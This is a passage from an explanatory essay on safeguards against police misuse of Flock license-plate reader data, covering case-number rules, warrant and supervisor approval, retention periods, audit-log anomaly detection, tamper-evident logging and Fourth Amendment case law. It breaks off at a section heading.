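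A written policy requiring a case number is weaker than software that refuses to search without one. Alexandria, Virginia, had such a policy, and the Alexandria Times found at least 56 apparent violations, most of them searches that lacked a case number or an adequate explanation.

In July 2025, Flock began offering departments a setting that requires a case number. Wyden found that another case-number setting weakened protections for other towns, because officers in a department that turned it on no longer had to give any reason when they searched cameras belonging to someone else. Flock removed that setting on August 18, 2025, shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

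The company left the newer setting optional for a year. Langley told the Post that he had hoped local lawmakers would make departments switch on the optional safeguards, but "they haven't". Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer who studied Flock's effect on car theft, said in AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026) that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen "curiosity searches". EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Langley eventually conceded to the BBC that groups such as the ACLU were right about case numbers.

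On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that by the end of the year every police search would need a code from the department's case records. It repeated the deadline to the Senate in September, and the deadline was still in its announcement in November. By early December there was no public count of how many of its roughly 7,000 police agencies already required the codes, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was on schedule. Langley called the results from departments that had tried the setting "promising" but gave no figures. When Flock announced its job cuts on December 2, it also promised a new product to curb abuse (Cox, 2026, *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*).

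Requiring a case number will stop officers who won't make the effort to lie, but it may not stop the others. An officer in Evansville, Indiana, who used Clearview AI for personal searches entered a real case number. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* noted that Flock's announcement did not make clear how the system would stop an officer who lied about the reason for a search.

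How well a case number requirement prevents misuse depends largely on what the software checks. At a minimum, it can check that the number exists. It could also check that the case is open and that the officer is working on it, so that an officer stalking someone could misuse only his own cases. The strictest version would refuse any plate that does not appear in the case file, but that would block a lot of legitimate work, since detectives often search a plate before they know whether it matters. Even without such checks, a human reviewer can use the case number to investigate a search, and Flock's audit software is meant to detect when one plate is searched under several case numbers, according to Techlicious.

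Flock's rule applies only to its own customers, and the deputy in the Florida Keys who put an actress's car on a watchlist was using a competitor's system. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University welcomed the change but said the law should require a safeguard like this, rather than leaving it to one company. Flock's strongest sanction is to drop a customer. In October Langley said the company had never done this over abuse but would drop a customer that knowingly broke the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Flock CEO*.

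### Approval by a colleague or a judge

Every control so far relies on what the officer enters into the system. A second person reviewing the request can ask questions, and an officer trying to stalk his ex-wife would have to justify the search to someone who might recognize her name.

Requiring a supervisor to approve each search would take the average agency little staff time. In June 2026, about 3,075 agencies ran 615,000 searches that included the Texas state police's cameras, an average of 200 per agency. At two minutes each, a supervisor would spend less than seven hours a month approving them. The Georgia sheriff's office that ran 6,700 of these searches would need about 223 hours, more than one full-time job. The delay is a bigger problem at night, when a small department may have one officer on duty and nobody to approve a search.

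Requiring a second person's approval fails when that person is the searcher's friend or subordinate. The Georgia deputy was a second person, and he still ran the searches his co-worker asked for. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and deputy chief both resigned over allegations that they tracked the chief's ex-wife. An approver from another agency would be more independent, but slower and less able to judge whether the request makes sense.

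Critics who want judges involved think the police should not approve their own searches. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called Flock's changes "window dressing" because officers would still decide whom to search and when. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told AP that the changes were "better than the opposite" but that his minimum would include judicial checks on access. To get a warrant, an officer must swear to facts that give good reason to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime. An officer looking for his ex-wife would have to lie to a court in writing, a more serious step than picking "burglary" from a menu of reasons. A judge might also have refused a warrant for the Johnson County search, since prosecutors there said the law did not allow them to charge the woman.

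Police object to a warrant requirement because a plate lead is often most useful in the first hour. Speed matters most in kidnappings and shootings, but those are a small share of searches. Nearly one in ten of the June searches in Texas was for a traffic infraction, and few judges would sign a warrant for that. Whether a warrant rule should block such searches depends on what one thinks a plate database is for.

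A stronger objection to requiring warrants is that detectives often use plate readers to find a suspect, before they have the evidence a warrant requires. If a witness saw a white van leave a burglary, the police do not yet have good reason to suspect any particular van, so they could not get a warrant for one. A warrant fits much better when an officer already has a name or a plate and wants to know where that person has been, which is the search that stalkers run. A rule could therefore require a warrant to look up one vehicle's past movements, but let officers check a short period around a reported crime with only a case number. Alerts for stolen cars would not need a warrant either. The rule would have to say that a judge must issue the warrant, because immigration agents issue their own.

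Chuck Wexler, head of the policing think tank Police Executive Research Forum, also thinks police can strike a balance, but he expects department policy to provide it. Department policy did not prevent the cases on the Institute for Justice's list, although nobody knows how many more there would have been without it.

### Exceptions for emergencies

Any rule that slows officers down needs an exception for emergencies, but officers can use the exception so often that the rule has little effect. Flock will let officers skip the case number in an emergency but will flag every such search for review by an administrator, who may be the police chief.

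A tighter version could let the officer search at once if someone's life is in danger or a suspect is fleeing. The system would limit the search to the last few hours and to cameras within driving distance, and alert a supervisor immediately. The officer would have until the end of the shift to supply a case number and a written explanation, or lose access. Publishing how often each department used the exception would show whether officers were using it routinely.

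The Johnson County case shows why limits on time and place matter. The sheriff said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death. If that was why his deputies searched, they needed to know where her car was that evening. They did not need a month of records from cameras across the country, though those records would have helped show where she had been.

### How long the records last

Once a record is deleted, no one can search it, even if other controls fail. In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current period unless they choose the shorter one, so the change will reach most of the network slowly, if at all. A department that wants to keep data longer than the default needs approval from an elected official or body, and the maximum is one year. Flock told the Senate that about 3 percent of its police customers keep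 data for more than 30 days.

If an officer searches his ex-wife's plate every Sunday night and saves the results, after a year he will have every sighting the cameras made, whether the system keeps data for seven days or 30. Even with seven-day retention, each search returns everything since the last one. The shorter period limits him only when he starts tracking someone new, because his first search goes back a week instead of a month. The table uses the rate at which Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt, one of the drivers who sued the city.

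| Retention period | Sightings in a first search | Searches needed for a complete year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 106 | 13 |
| 7 days | 25 | 53 |
| 48 hours | 7 | 183 |

A shorter retention period has a second, smaller benefit, shown in the last column. It forces a persistent stalker to search more often, which leaves more searches for an auditor to find. The ACLU recommends 48 hours. But many of the accused officers were already searching several times a day, so a shorter period would not have made them search more often, and an officer who puts a car on a watchlist needs no stored records at all. Deleting the stored records also doesn't remove copies that someone has already made. Authorities in Florida arrested a state trooper accused of sending Flock data to other people over Snapchat.

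Short retention periods do more to prevent repurposing. Police can't look up who drove to a protest last month if the records were deleted after a week. The Johnson County search, which covered a month of records, would have found about a quarter as much if every town had kept its records for only seven days.

How much police lose depends on how often they need older records. Langley says that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week. The ACLU quotes Flock making the broader claim that this is true of "roughly 90 percent of all searches". The difference matters because detectives use full-plate searches to trace a known suspect's past, and those searches may reach back further.

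For the remaining cases Flock is adding Evidence Mode, which preserves records beyond the normal limit. Langley describes detectives choosing specific records for an active investigation. The ACLU quotes a looser description, in which data is preserved whenever a search is tied to a case number. Flock is about to require a case number for every search, so if the looser description is right, every search would preserve its results, and the seven-day limit would apply only to records that no search had returned. The ACLU warns that in the worst case the system could keep all the data indefinitely. Even if Evidence Mode keeps only search results, it would hold records of many innocent drivers, because a search for white vans returns everyone's white vans. A stalker could also save his ex-wife's records under a false case number.

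A safer version would make an officer pick individual records, have someone outside the investigation approve them, and delete them when the case ended.

A deletion rule also has to work in practice. In Bangor, Maine, plate readers made by Leonardo kept data longer than the 21 days state law allows. When the city learned of this, the company's technicians could not fix it.

### Designs that reveal less

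Some systems protect people by giving the operator less to see. Each gives up something that police or camera owners want.

Masking software blurs faces in the footage that ordinary operators watch and keeps the original in a locked copy. If something happens, an authorised person unlocks the relevant minutes. This suits a shopping centre or a station, where a guard can see a fight without knowing who is in it. But the software can only blur the faces it detects. If it detects a face in 99 percent of frames, someone in view for ten seconds at 25 frames a second will still appear unmasked in two or three frames, and one clear frame is enough for face recognition. A man who knows a woman's coat and walk can also recognise her when her face is blurred.

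A camera can also do the analysis itself and send out only the result. A plate reader built this way would compare each plate with the hot list inside the camera and delete the record if there was no match. New Hampshire comes close, since its law gives police three minutes to delete most plate records that match nothing. Police there can still find a stolen car but can't go back to see which cars passed a murder scene. Nobody can look up an ex-wife's past movements, although a deputy who can add her plate to the list still gets an alert whenever she drives past a camera. Residents have to trust that the software does what the police say, because a camera that deletes everything looks the same as one that stores it.

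With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's devices hold the keys to home video, so staff at the company that stores it cannot open the files. If Ring had used it in 2017, the employee who watched thousands of recordings belonging to women could not have done so. Ring has offered it as an option since 2021, but turning it on disables features that require Ring's servers to process unencrypted video, including person detection. Apple avoids some of this loss by analysing video on a device in the home, such as an Apple TV, before encrypting and uploading it, but the owner has to buy that device. Encryption also makes it harder for police to get footage from the company, so they have to ask the owner. It does not protect against an abusive partner whose own phone holds a key.

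Query systems restrict access the most, because they let people ask questions about video without seeing it. The best known is Privid, which Frank Cangialosi and colleagues at MIT, Princeton and other universities published in 2022. A city planner who wants to know how many people enter a square each day, for example, submits a program that counts them. Privid cuts the video into short chunks, runs the program separately on each one, and limits how many results the program may return per chunk. It then sums the results and adds random noise before giving the planner the total.

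The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's presence. Say that the system protects anyone who is in view for at most ρ seconds at a time, on at most K occasions. If each chunk lasts c seconds, one appearance can touch at most 1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉ chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the program may return at most R results per chunk, one person can change the total by no more than

Δ = K × R × (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉)

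Privid draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with scale Δ/ε. ε sets how much an answer may reveal, and smaller values mean more noise. If a person appears once for up to 30 seconds, the appearance can span two 30-second chunks, so with at most 10 results per chunk, Δ is 1 × 10 × 2 = 20. If ε is 1, the answer will be off by more than 60 only about one time in 20. On a true count of 5,000 people, an error of 60 is about 1 percent. But if someone asks whether one particular woman crossed the square, the true answer is 0 or 1, and noise of that size hides which it is.

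Privid protects people according to how long they are in view, so it does not need to find every face. In the researchers' tests, its answers were 79 to 99 percent as accurate as those of a system without the protection. Someone who stays in view longer than the limit, such as a stallholder who is there all day, gets weaker protection. Each question uses up part of a fixed allowance, because an analyst who could ask the same thing many times could average out the noise. Once the allowance is used up, the system stops answering questions about that footage.

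This works for traffic planning and crowd counting, but not for finding a suspect, because the noise is meant to hide individuals. A police force would still want the original video, and Privid doesn't restrict whoever holds it.

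## Access logs and the detection of misuse

An officer with a valid login can get past most of the controls that apply before a search by giving a false but plausible reason for it. Catching the misuse afterwards requires someone to review the access log.

### What a log entry contains

Flock's most detailed log covers a department's own searches, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from the website that collects these records. An invented entry with the main fields might look like this:

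| Field | Invented entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | R. Dale, patrol | Who else could have used the account |
| Time of search | Sunday, June 14, 2026, 1:52 a.m. | Whether Dale was on duty |
| Plate | ABC 1234 | How often he has searched it before |
| Period searched | Previous 30 days | Whether the case needed so long a period |
| Cameras searched | 412 | Whether the case needed so wide an area |
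| Reason | Burglary | Whether the case is a burglary |
| Case number | 26-01873 | Whether the case file mentions the car |

Nothing in this entry looks wrong, but it becomes suspicious if Dale was off duty, if the burglary file mentions no such car, or if he has searched the same plate 40 times since May. An auditor needs the duty roster, the case records and the rest of the log to check this, so a supervisor who reads entries one at a time will miss most misuse.

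The listed fields don't include the search results. Once the system has deleted the sightings, an investigator can prove that Dale looked for the car but may not be able to tell what he learned about its driver. A separate event log records when a plate is added to a watchlist, along with new users, changes to sharing and the opening of live camera streams. An auditor who reads only the search log would miss an officer who relies on watchlist alerts.

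Real entries often contain much less than the invented one, as with the vague reasons in Norfolk's log. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a campaign group obtained the police logs in Joplin, Missouri, and found that 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs". Officers had linked fewer than 3 percent of the searches to a criminal case. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, ran more than 6,700 searches in 19 months with no reason except "investigation" or a variant of it, according to the Wisconsin Examiner.

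Most officers who enter a one-word reason for a search are probably just in a hurry. But such a reason gives an auditor nothing to compare with a case file, so the auditor cannot tell honest searches from dishonest ones. Misspellings also make searches harder to count. When Range Media analysed 2.3 million searches of Spokane County's cameras in Washington State, it found that anyone counting the drug cases would also have to look for "drigs" and "drygs".

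Outside agencies ran many of those searches. To verify one, a department is meant to phone the agency that ran it and read out the entry's ID number, according to *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* by Cris van Pelt, the creator of Have I Been Flocked. The Spokane County searches came to about 13,000 a day. At two minutes a call, checking them all would take about 440 hours of staff time every day.

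### How the known cases came to light

The Institute for Justice lists 279 incidents, about 215 of them cases of individual misuse. Only 36 of those entries include how the misuse surfaced. Police statements, news reports and court records supply the answer for another 26 people on the list:

| How the misuse surfaced | Institute's entries | With other accounts added |
|---|---|---|
| An audit by the department | 16 | 41 |
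| A reporter's questions or reading of the logs | 10 | 10 |
| A complaint from the victim or someone else | 5 | 6 |
| Have I Been Flocked | 3 | 3 |
| Colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| An investigation of another officer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 62 |

All but two of the added cases are in Georgia, where many departments audited their logs in the summer of 2026. DeKalb County suspended eight employees and Savannah fired six (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). The Fayetteville police found three people misusing the system while testing a new audit feature, according to a police statement in The Citizen's *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (2026). The others include the five officers in Albany and a deputy in Greene County, whose case is in AJC's *More Georgia officers arrested for Flock camera misuse, officials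 say* (2026).

The table probably overstates the role of audits, because a department has more reason to announce that its own audit caught an officer than to mention that a reporter called first. The table doesn't show how the misuse was detected for more than 150 people on the list, including three deputies charged in Bibb County, Georgia. Audits are also a recent source of cases. Only two of the institute's 16 audit entries, from Florida and South Carolina, are dated before April 2026, when Flock launched its automated audit tool.

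Reporters found several cases by looking for unusual patterns in logs that the police already had. The Florida news outlet TCPalm noticed such patterns in data from Pinellas County, where a deputy had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. USA Today found that an officer in Eastpointe, Michigan, had searched one plate more than 600 times in 10 months, and that another officer had searched one plate 60 times in one day. Sorting the log by plate would have revealed this. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about it.

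The website Have I Been Flocked lets drivers check whether their license plates appear in search logs that governments have released. It holds records of more than 241 million searches covering over 4.6 million plates, according to TechRadar's *Have you been Flocked?*. Someone in Berkeley, Illinois, found their plate there, which led to an investigation of an officer, who then resigned. But the site has only the released logs, so a driver who finds nothing can't be sure that nobody searched for their plate.

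Colleagues can see what an officer does at his desk, but few reported cases of misuse start with them. In one exception, an officer in Orange City, Florida, searched for his ex-girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15 times. A colleague noticed, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*.

In Chandler, Arizona, an audit found a search pattern that police work could not explain, the first in three years, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). The city then stopped using its 40 cameras. The three years without such a finding could mean that nobody misused the system or that the audits missed the misuse.

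Austin's police audited their plate readers every quarter, but the audits mostly reported figures the city council had asked for, such as scans, matches and arrests. Staff separately checked whether officers followed the rules, but these checks had no set frequency or method, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025). When staff found an improper entry, they contacted the officer or a supervisor to correct it. This gives a dishonest officer a chance to supply a false case number later.

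Checking a random sample of searches is a weak way to find an officer who is stalking someone. If 1 percent of a department's searches are improper and a supervisor checks 50 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one improper search is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, and the supervisor would still have to recognise it. Software that counts how often each officer searches each licence plate can cover the whole log.

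### How automated flagging works

Flock's Audit Assistance tool constantly scans a department's searches for patterns that are unusual for that department, and brings them to an administrator or commander, according to Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). These patterns include repeated searches for the same vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. Flock's announcement gives no formula for identifying them.

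Have I Been Flocked has described its own scoring, in Have I Been Flocked's *Search Anomaly Index (SAI)*, and it shows how such software can work. It compares each search with the operator's usual hours, number of searches and scope. Part of the score is a z-score, which measures how far a number is from someone's average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the number of searches on a given day, μ is the officer's daily average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number normally varies. An officer who averages 6 searches a day with a standard deviation of 2 gets a z-score of 2 on a day with 10 searches. The site calls scores between 1.75 and 5 "elevated" and scores of 8 or more "critical". It also applies a fivefold penalty to searches outside the officer's shift. If the penalty multiplies the score, 10 searches on a day off would score 10 and count as critical.

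The site also rates how evenly an account's searches are spread around the clock, on a scale from 0 to 3.18, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. The maximum matches the natural logarithm of 24, which suggests that the measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₄ ln p₂₄)

where each p is the share of the searches made in one hour of the day. Someone who searches evenly through an eight-hour shift scores ln 8, or 2.08. A much higher score could come from an officer who checks on someone day and night, or from several people sharing a login.

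Methods that look for unusual behaviour work badly where misuse is common. The police department in Niceville, Florida, fired an officer over 192 improper searches. He said that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly, but the police chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, a tool that compared him with his colleagues might have found nothing odd. A tool that compares an officer only with his own past has a similar weakness, because stalking looks normal for someone who has done it since his first week.

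Flagging can also miss officers who search rarely. The officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, who tracked his pregnant girlfriend allegedly ran only five unauthorised searches, according to The Marshall Project's *The troubling personal side of public surveillance*. She found out because he texted her. Software would have had trouble telling those searches from ordinary work.

Flock's Audit Assistance tool has caught officers whom nobody had reported. Flock calls Albany the first publicly confirmed case in which the tool helped to identify misconduct (Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026)). After the firings in Savannah, the mayor said, "The safeguards worked," although two of the officers there had allegedly run 400 or more searches each by then. In Sarasota, Florida, a reporter's query prompted the investigation of an officer who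 had searched one plate hundreds of times. The police had switched the tool on, according to Sarasota Magazine (2026), but they may have done so only after the reporter asked.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Even a good detection tool can flag more honest officers than dishonest ones if misuse is rare, just as most face recognition alerts for a rare target are false. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that 280 of Flock's 140,000 active users misuse their access, and that the tool flags 80 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 224 users who misuse their access and about 1,400 who do not.

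| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing their access | 280 | 224 |
| Honest | 139,720 | 1,397 |
| Total | 140,000 | 1,621 |

Only 224 of the 1,621 flags, about 14 percent, are correct. The rest might include a flag on a detective who looked up a kidnapper's car 30 times in one night.

The tool can still be worth using. Spread over about 7,000 police agencies, 1,621 flags is less than one for every four agencies, and a supervisor can often settle one by opening a case file. But the work grows if the tool runs a new check every month. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent a month, it would raise nearly 17,000 false flags a year.

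False flags will also do more harm under Flock's new rules. KTNV reported that the company is making Audit Assistance compulsory by the end of 2026, and that a flagged user will lose access until an administrator has reviewed the searches. That stops a stalker quickly, but it could also lock out a detective during a murder case. A supervisor who clears six honest officers for every dishonest one may start clearing everyone without reviewing their searches.

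The share of correct flags also depends on how common misuse is. If 1,400 users were misusing their access instead of 280, about 45 percent of the same tool's flags would be correct. Flock could help outsiders estimate how common misuse is by publishing how many flags its tool raises and how many of them reviewers confirm.

### How much misuse goes undetected

David Ulevitch, the Flock investor who called the known cases a nonissue, also argued that the officers involved would have escaped discipline without Flock. That may be true of officers who would have stalked someone anyway, but others might never have done so if Flock had not made it so easy.

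The known cases involve a small share of Flock's users, but how many are found depends on how thoroughly people check for misuse. The institute's list nearly doubled in the two months to mid-October. Officers' behaviour can't have changed that fast, and many of the new entries describe searches from months or years before. When the Washington Post counted its 50 cases, only about a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance.

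The ACLU replies that nobody can say whether Flock's tools catch 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent, and that no independent evaluator has tested them. If the 215 known cases were 95 percent of the total, about 226 people would have misused the system, or one active user in 620. That is a low rate for a large workforce, but the misuse still harms the people those officers followed. If the known cases were 5 percent, 4,300 people would have misused it, or one in 33. At that rate, a police force with 100 users would have about three who misused the system.

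Researchers who count animals or drug users face the same problem, and they often use a method called capture-recapture. It needs two ways of finding cases that work independently of each other. Suppose that audits find 60 officers, complaints find 40, and 8 officers are in both groups. The audits found 8 of the 40 officers whom victims had complained about, so they appear to catch 20 percent of offenders. If the 60 are 20 percent of the total, there are 300. The general formula is

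N = (a × c) / b

where a is the number found by audit, c the number found by complaint and b the number found by both. In this invented example, people know about 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 officers, and 208 remain undetected. The result is sensitive to the overlap. If 4 officers were in both groups, the estimate would be 600, and if 12 were, it would be 200.

Audits and complaints are probably not independent. An officer who searches 2,000 times is more likely both to trigger a flag and to frighten his victim into complaining, which makes the overlap between the two too large and the estimate of misuse too low. The method would miss most officers who search rarely and tell nobody, since they are likely to escape both. An audit could also end the misuse before the victim notices, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The method would require departments to record every way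 a case surfaced, but the institute's entries usually include one at most.

A simple test of a tool that looks for misuse in access logs would be to run it on the old logs of officers whom victims had reported and see how many it flagged. Evaluators could also plant fake misuse in real logs. Corkill, Friedland and colleagues (2013) tested their insider-threat detection software this way, using data from a company that monitored its employees' computers. A separate team inserted invented misconduct for the software to find. Planted cases would show how well a tool detects the kinds of misuse that testers think of, but not how common misuse is.

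### Who audits the auditor

Milwaukee police assigned a detective to investigate a colleague's Flock searches, but the detective had allegedly used the system himself to track two people over a year. In Conyers, Georgia, the person charged was a supervisor in the police department's real-time crime centre.

Audit Assistance sends its alerts to the department's administrators and supervisors. In Braselton, Georgia, the police chief was the stalker, so an alert would have helped only if it had gone to someone who could act against him. A sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's car hundreds of times. According to his successor, he was still searching several times a day after a prosecutor had complained about him to the state attorney general. The sheriff said he had been checking the system's reliability, and the attorney general's office decided it could not prove a crime.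 Flock's automatic lockout might have interrupted his searches, but only until an administrator restored his access, and the administrators worked for him.

A better arrangement would be to send a copy of every flag to someone outside the department, such as a city auditor or a state police agency. Larger departments could exchange logs. Outside reviewers would know less about the officers and cases than insiders do, but they could insist on an explanation.

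### Making changes to a log visible

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Flock Safety calls its logs "tamper-proof" in *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026). However, the Institute for Justice lists a former officer in West Chester, Ohio, who got five years' probation in a case over alleged tampering with Flock data and images.

Van Pelt compared copies of the search log that police in West Des Moines, Iowa, publish online. Each copy covers the previous 30 days, so two copies downloaded a day apart should match except for the oldest and newest entries. Instead, about 3 to 7 percent of the entries changed each time. The copy from March 23, 2026, included two searches from March 4 with the reason "invest". A day later, two others with different ID numbers and times had replaced them. The number of entries removed always equalled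 the number added, and 17 entries disappeared and later came back.

This doesn't prove that anyone deleted evidence. Van Pelt suggests that the log may draw on inconsistent copies of a database, and a page that showed only a sample of searches would produce the same pattern. He examined the heavily redacted public log, so the department's internal log may be stable. But an auditor working from the public version could reach different conclusions on different days. For example, if an officer's shift ended at 9:30 p.m., a search logged at 9 p.m. would look routine, but one logged at 9:45 p.m. would not.

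Cryptographers have a standard way to make changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. If someone changes entry 5, then h₅ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

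A chain of fingerprints (hashes) does not by itself stop whoever runs the log from forging it, since they can change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. Someone outside, such as the city clerk, a court or a newspaper, therefore has to save the latest fingerprint each day, so that a forged log would no longer match the saved copies. These copies reveal nothing about the searches, because nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the log.

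Checking one entry in a chain means recalculating everything after it, so a Merkle tree is quicker. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the police need to supply only one fingerprint per level. The 615,000 searches that included the Texas state police's cameras in June 2026 would make a tree with 20 levels, so with 32-byte fingerprints each proof would take 640 bytes. Browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates.

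*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies similar ideas to sealed court orders that let American investigators obtain people's electronic records. For each order, a judge posts a cryptographic commitment to a public ledger. The commitment keeps the contents secret but prevents the judge from changing them later. Investigators and companies then publish zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true, such as that a request matches an order, without revealing anything else. Courts can also calculate totals together without showing each other their records.

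A police force could publish a commitment for each plate search and open it when the case ended. Each commitment would have to include a long random number, because otherwise anybody could guess the contents by trying every possible plate. There are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, and an ordinary graphics card could test them all within minutes.

Later work has tried to stop investigators from skipping the log. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer's *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021) describes a system that gives police access to encrypted messages only after they post evidence of a warrant to a public ledger. A plate database could similarly withhold results until an outside body had received the search's fingerprint.

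None of these methods can show whether an entry was true when the officer made it. If he searched for his ex-wife and cited a burglary case as the reason, the log would preserve that false reason. If he used someone else's login, the log would attribute the search to that person.

### Publishing logs

Reporters and victims have found misuse that departments overlooked, but publishing detailed logs can also harm people. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several police departments released logs without removing the license plate numbers. Because the logs included searches by thousands of other agencies, one department's mistake exposed investigations across the country. A drug dealer could check whether police had looked up his car. A violent husband who found a recent search for his plate might guess that his wife had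 reported him.

The ACLU goes further, warning that stalkers could use such data to learn about people's lives. That is a serious danger with records of where cars have been, but Have I Been Flocked publishes records of searches. Someone who enters a woman's plate there can learn that an operator looked for her car, and perhaps why, but not where the cameras saw it.

Flock responded by putting less in the logs. In an email to police in Niles, Illinois, Flock executive Colwell (2025, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*) said that the logs of outside searches would no longer include officers' names, plates, vehicle descriptions or written reasons. They would keep the searching agency's name, the date, the type of offence and an ID number. He said the change would protect investigations and officers. Flock has also let departments leave the search reason out of the logs they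 publish, according to its *Policy Pulse*.

These changes protect suspects' privacy and honest investigations, but they also protect officers who misuse the system. Without plate numbers in the logs, nobody outside the searching agency can see that 400 searches were for the same car, not even another police department whose cameras the officer searched. Have I Been Flocked argues that the redaction prevents victims and outside auditors from noticing suspicious searches. Getting logs can be difficult even without redaction. According to MuckRock's *Sunshine Law Request*, a sheriff's office in Putnam County, Florida, told a member of the public that it had no way to gather them, although Flock's guide explains how departments can download them.

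Departments could publish their search logs with each plate replaced by a code that stays the same throughout the log. A reader could then see that one account had searched 400 times for car 8C1F, mostly after midnight, without learning whose car it was. Departments would need a secret key to generate the codes, or anyone could work out the plates by trying them all. Someone who knew when police had searched for a particular car could still find its code and then its other searches. Publishing after a delay of 90 days and changing the key every few months would reduce that risk, and departments could hold back searches in open cases for longer. Reporters could still find patterns, but identifying the victim would require an independent official with the key.

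The ACLU's model law would keep license plates out of public records but make public the number of scans and the reasons officers gave, with exceptions for active investigations. People could also request the data on their own vehicles.

### Telling people that police searched for them

Some women did not know an officer had been tracking them until internal affairs investigators called. Others found out from the website Have I Been Flocked. A rule requiring notice would also reach people who had not heard from investigators and did not know about the website. Federal wiretap law already has such a rule, which generally requires a judge to have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless there is good reason to wait.

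Notifying everyone whose plate is searched is impractical, because the searches in Texas alone would require hundreds of thousands of letters a month, many to people whose cars merely resembled a suspect's. A department could instead limit notices to plates that one officer had searched, for example, ten times or more without recording the car in a case file. Few legitimate searches would meet that test. It would catch most of the stalkers with large search counts, but not the Menasha officer, who made five searches.

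A letter notifying a car's owner of a police search can also endanger the driver. Police may search for a woman's car because she has fled a violent husband, and if the car is in his name, the letter goes to him. The ACLU's model law requires everyone who regularly drives a shared car to consent before police release its data. That would stop the husband from getting the records alone, but it would also let him block her request. A safer rule for searches might tell any regular driver how many times officers had looked up the car, but not where or when, and let an advocate for abuse victims make the request for her. An outside agency should answer these requests, because in a town like Braselton the person handling them could be the one who ran the searches.

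## United States law on searches and on misuse

The Constitution determines whether American police need a warrant to search camera records, while state criminal law and civil lawsuits determine what happens to an officer who searches them for private reasons. An officer who uses the records to track his ex-wife breaks his department's rules whether or not he needed a warrant, but she would have a stronger case for suing him if the Constitution required one. The Constitution binds only the government, so it does not protect people from misuse by a landlord or a camera company's staff.

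### When watching becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. Watching someone in public has not usually counted as a search. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged phone booth, courts have asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had followed a car using a hidden radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no such expectation about their movements, because anyone could have seen where the car went. It left open whether "dragnet" surveillance would need different rules.

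*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) raised that problem, because police investigating robberies had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was a search. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia sets out the reasoning in the Norfolk case. Police could always tail a suspect briefly, but tailing someone for months took so many officers that they rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was compiling a record of all their movements. Phone records made compiling one cheap, covered people whom nobody had suspected at the time, and showed when people were in homes and doctors' offices. But the majority called its decision narrow and said it did not call security cameras into question.

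In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, applied *Carpenter* to Baltimore's surveillance planes. The planes did not fly at night and bad weather sometimes grounded them, but a narrow majority held that 45 days of images still recorded nearly everything people did outdoors in daylight. The judges accepted that people expect security cameras to film them on city streets, but objected to the stored record of everyone's movements. They held that the search took place when police looked at that record.

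### Two hours of phone data

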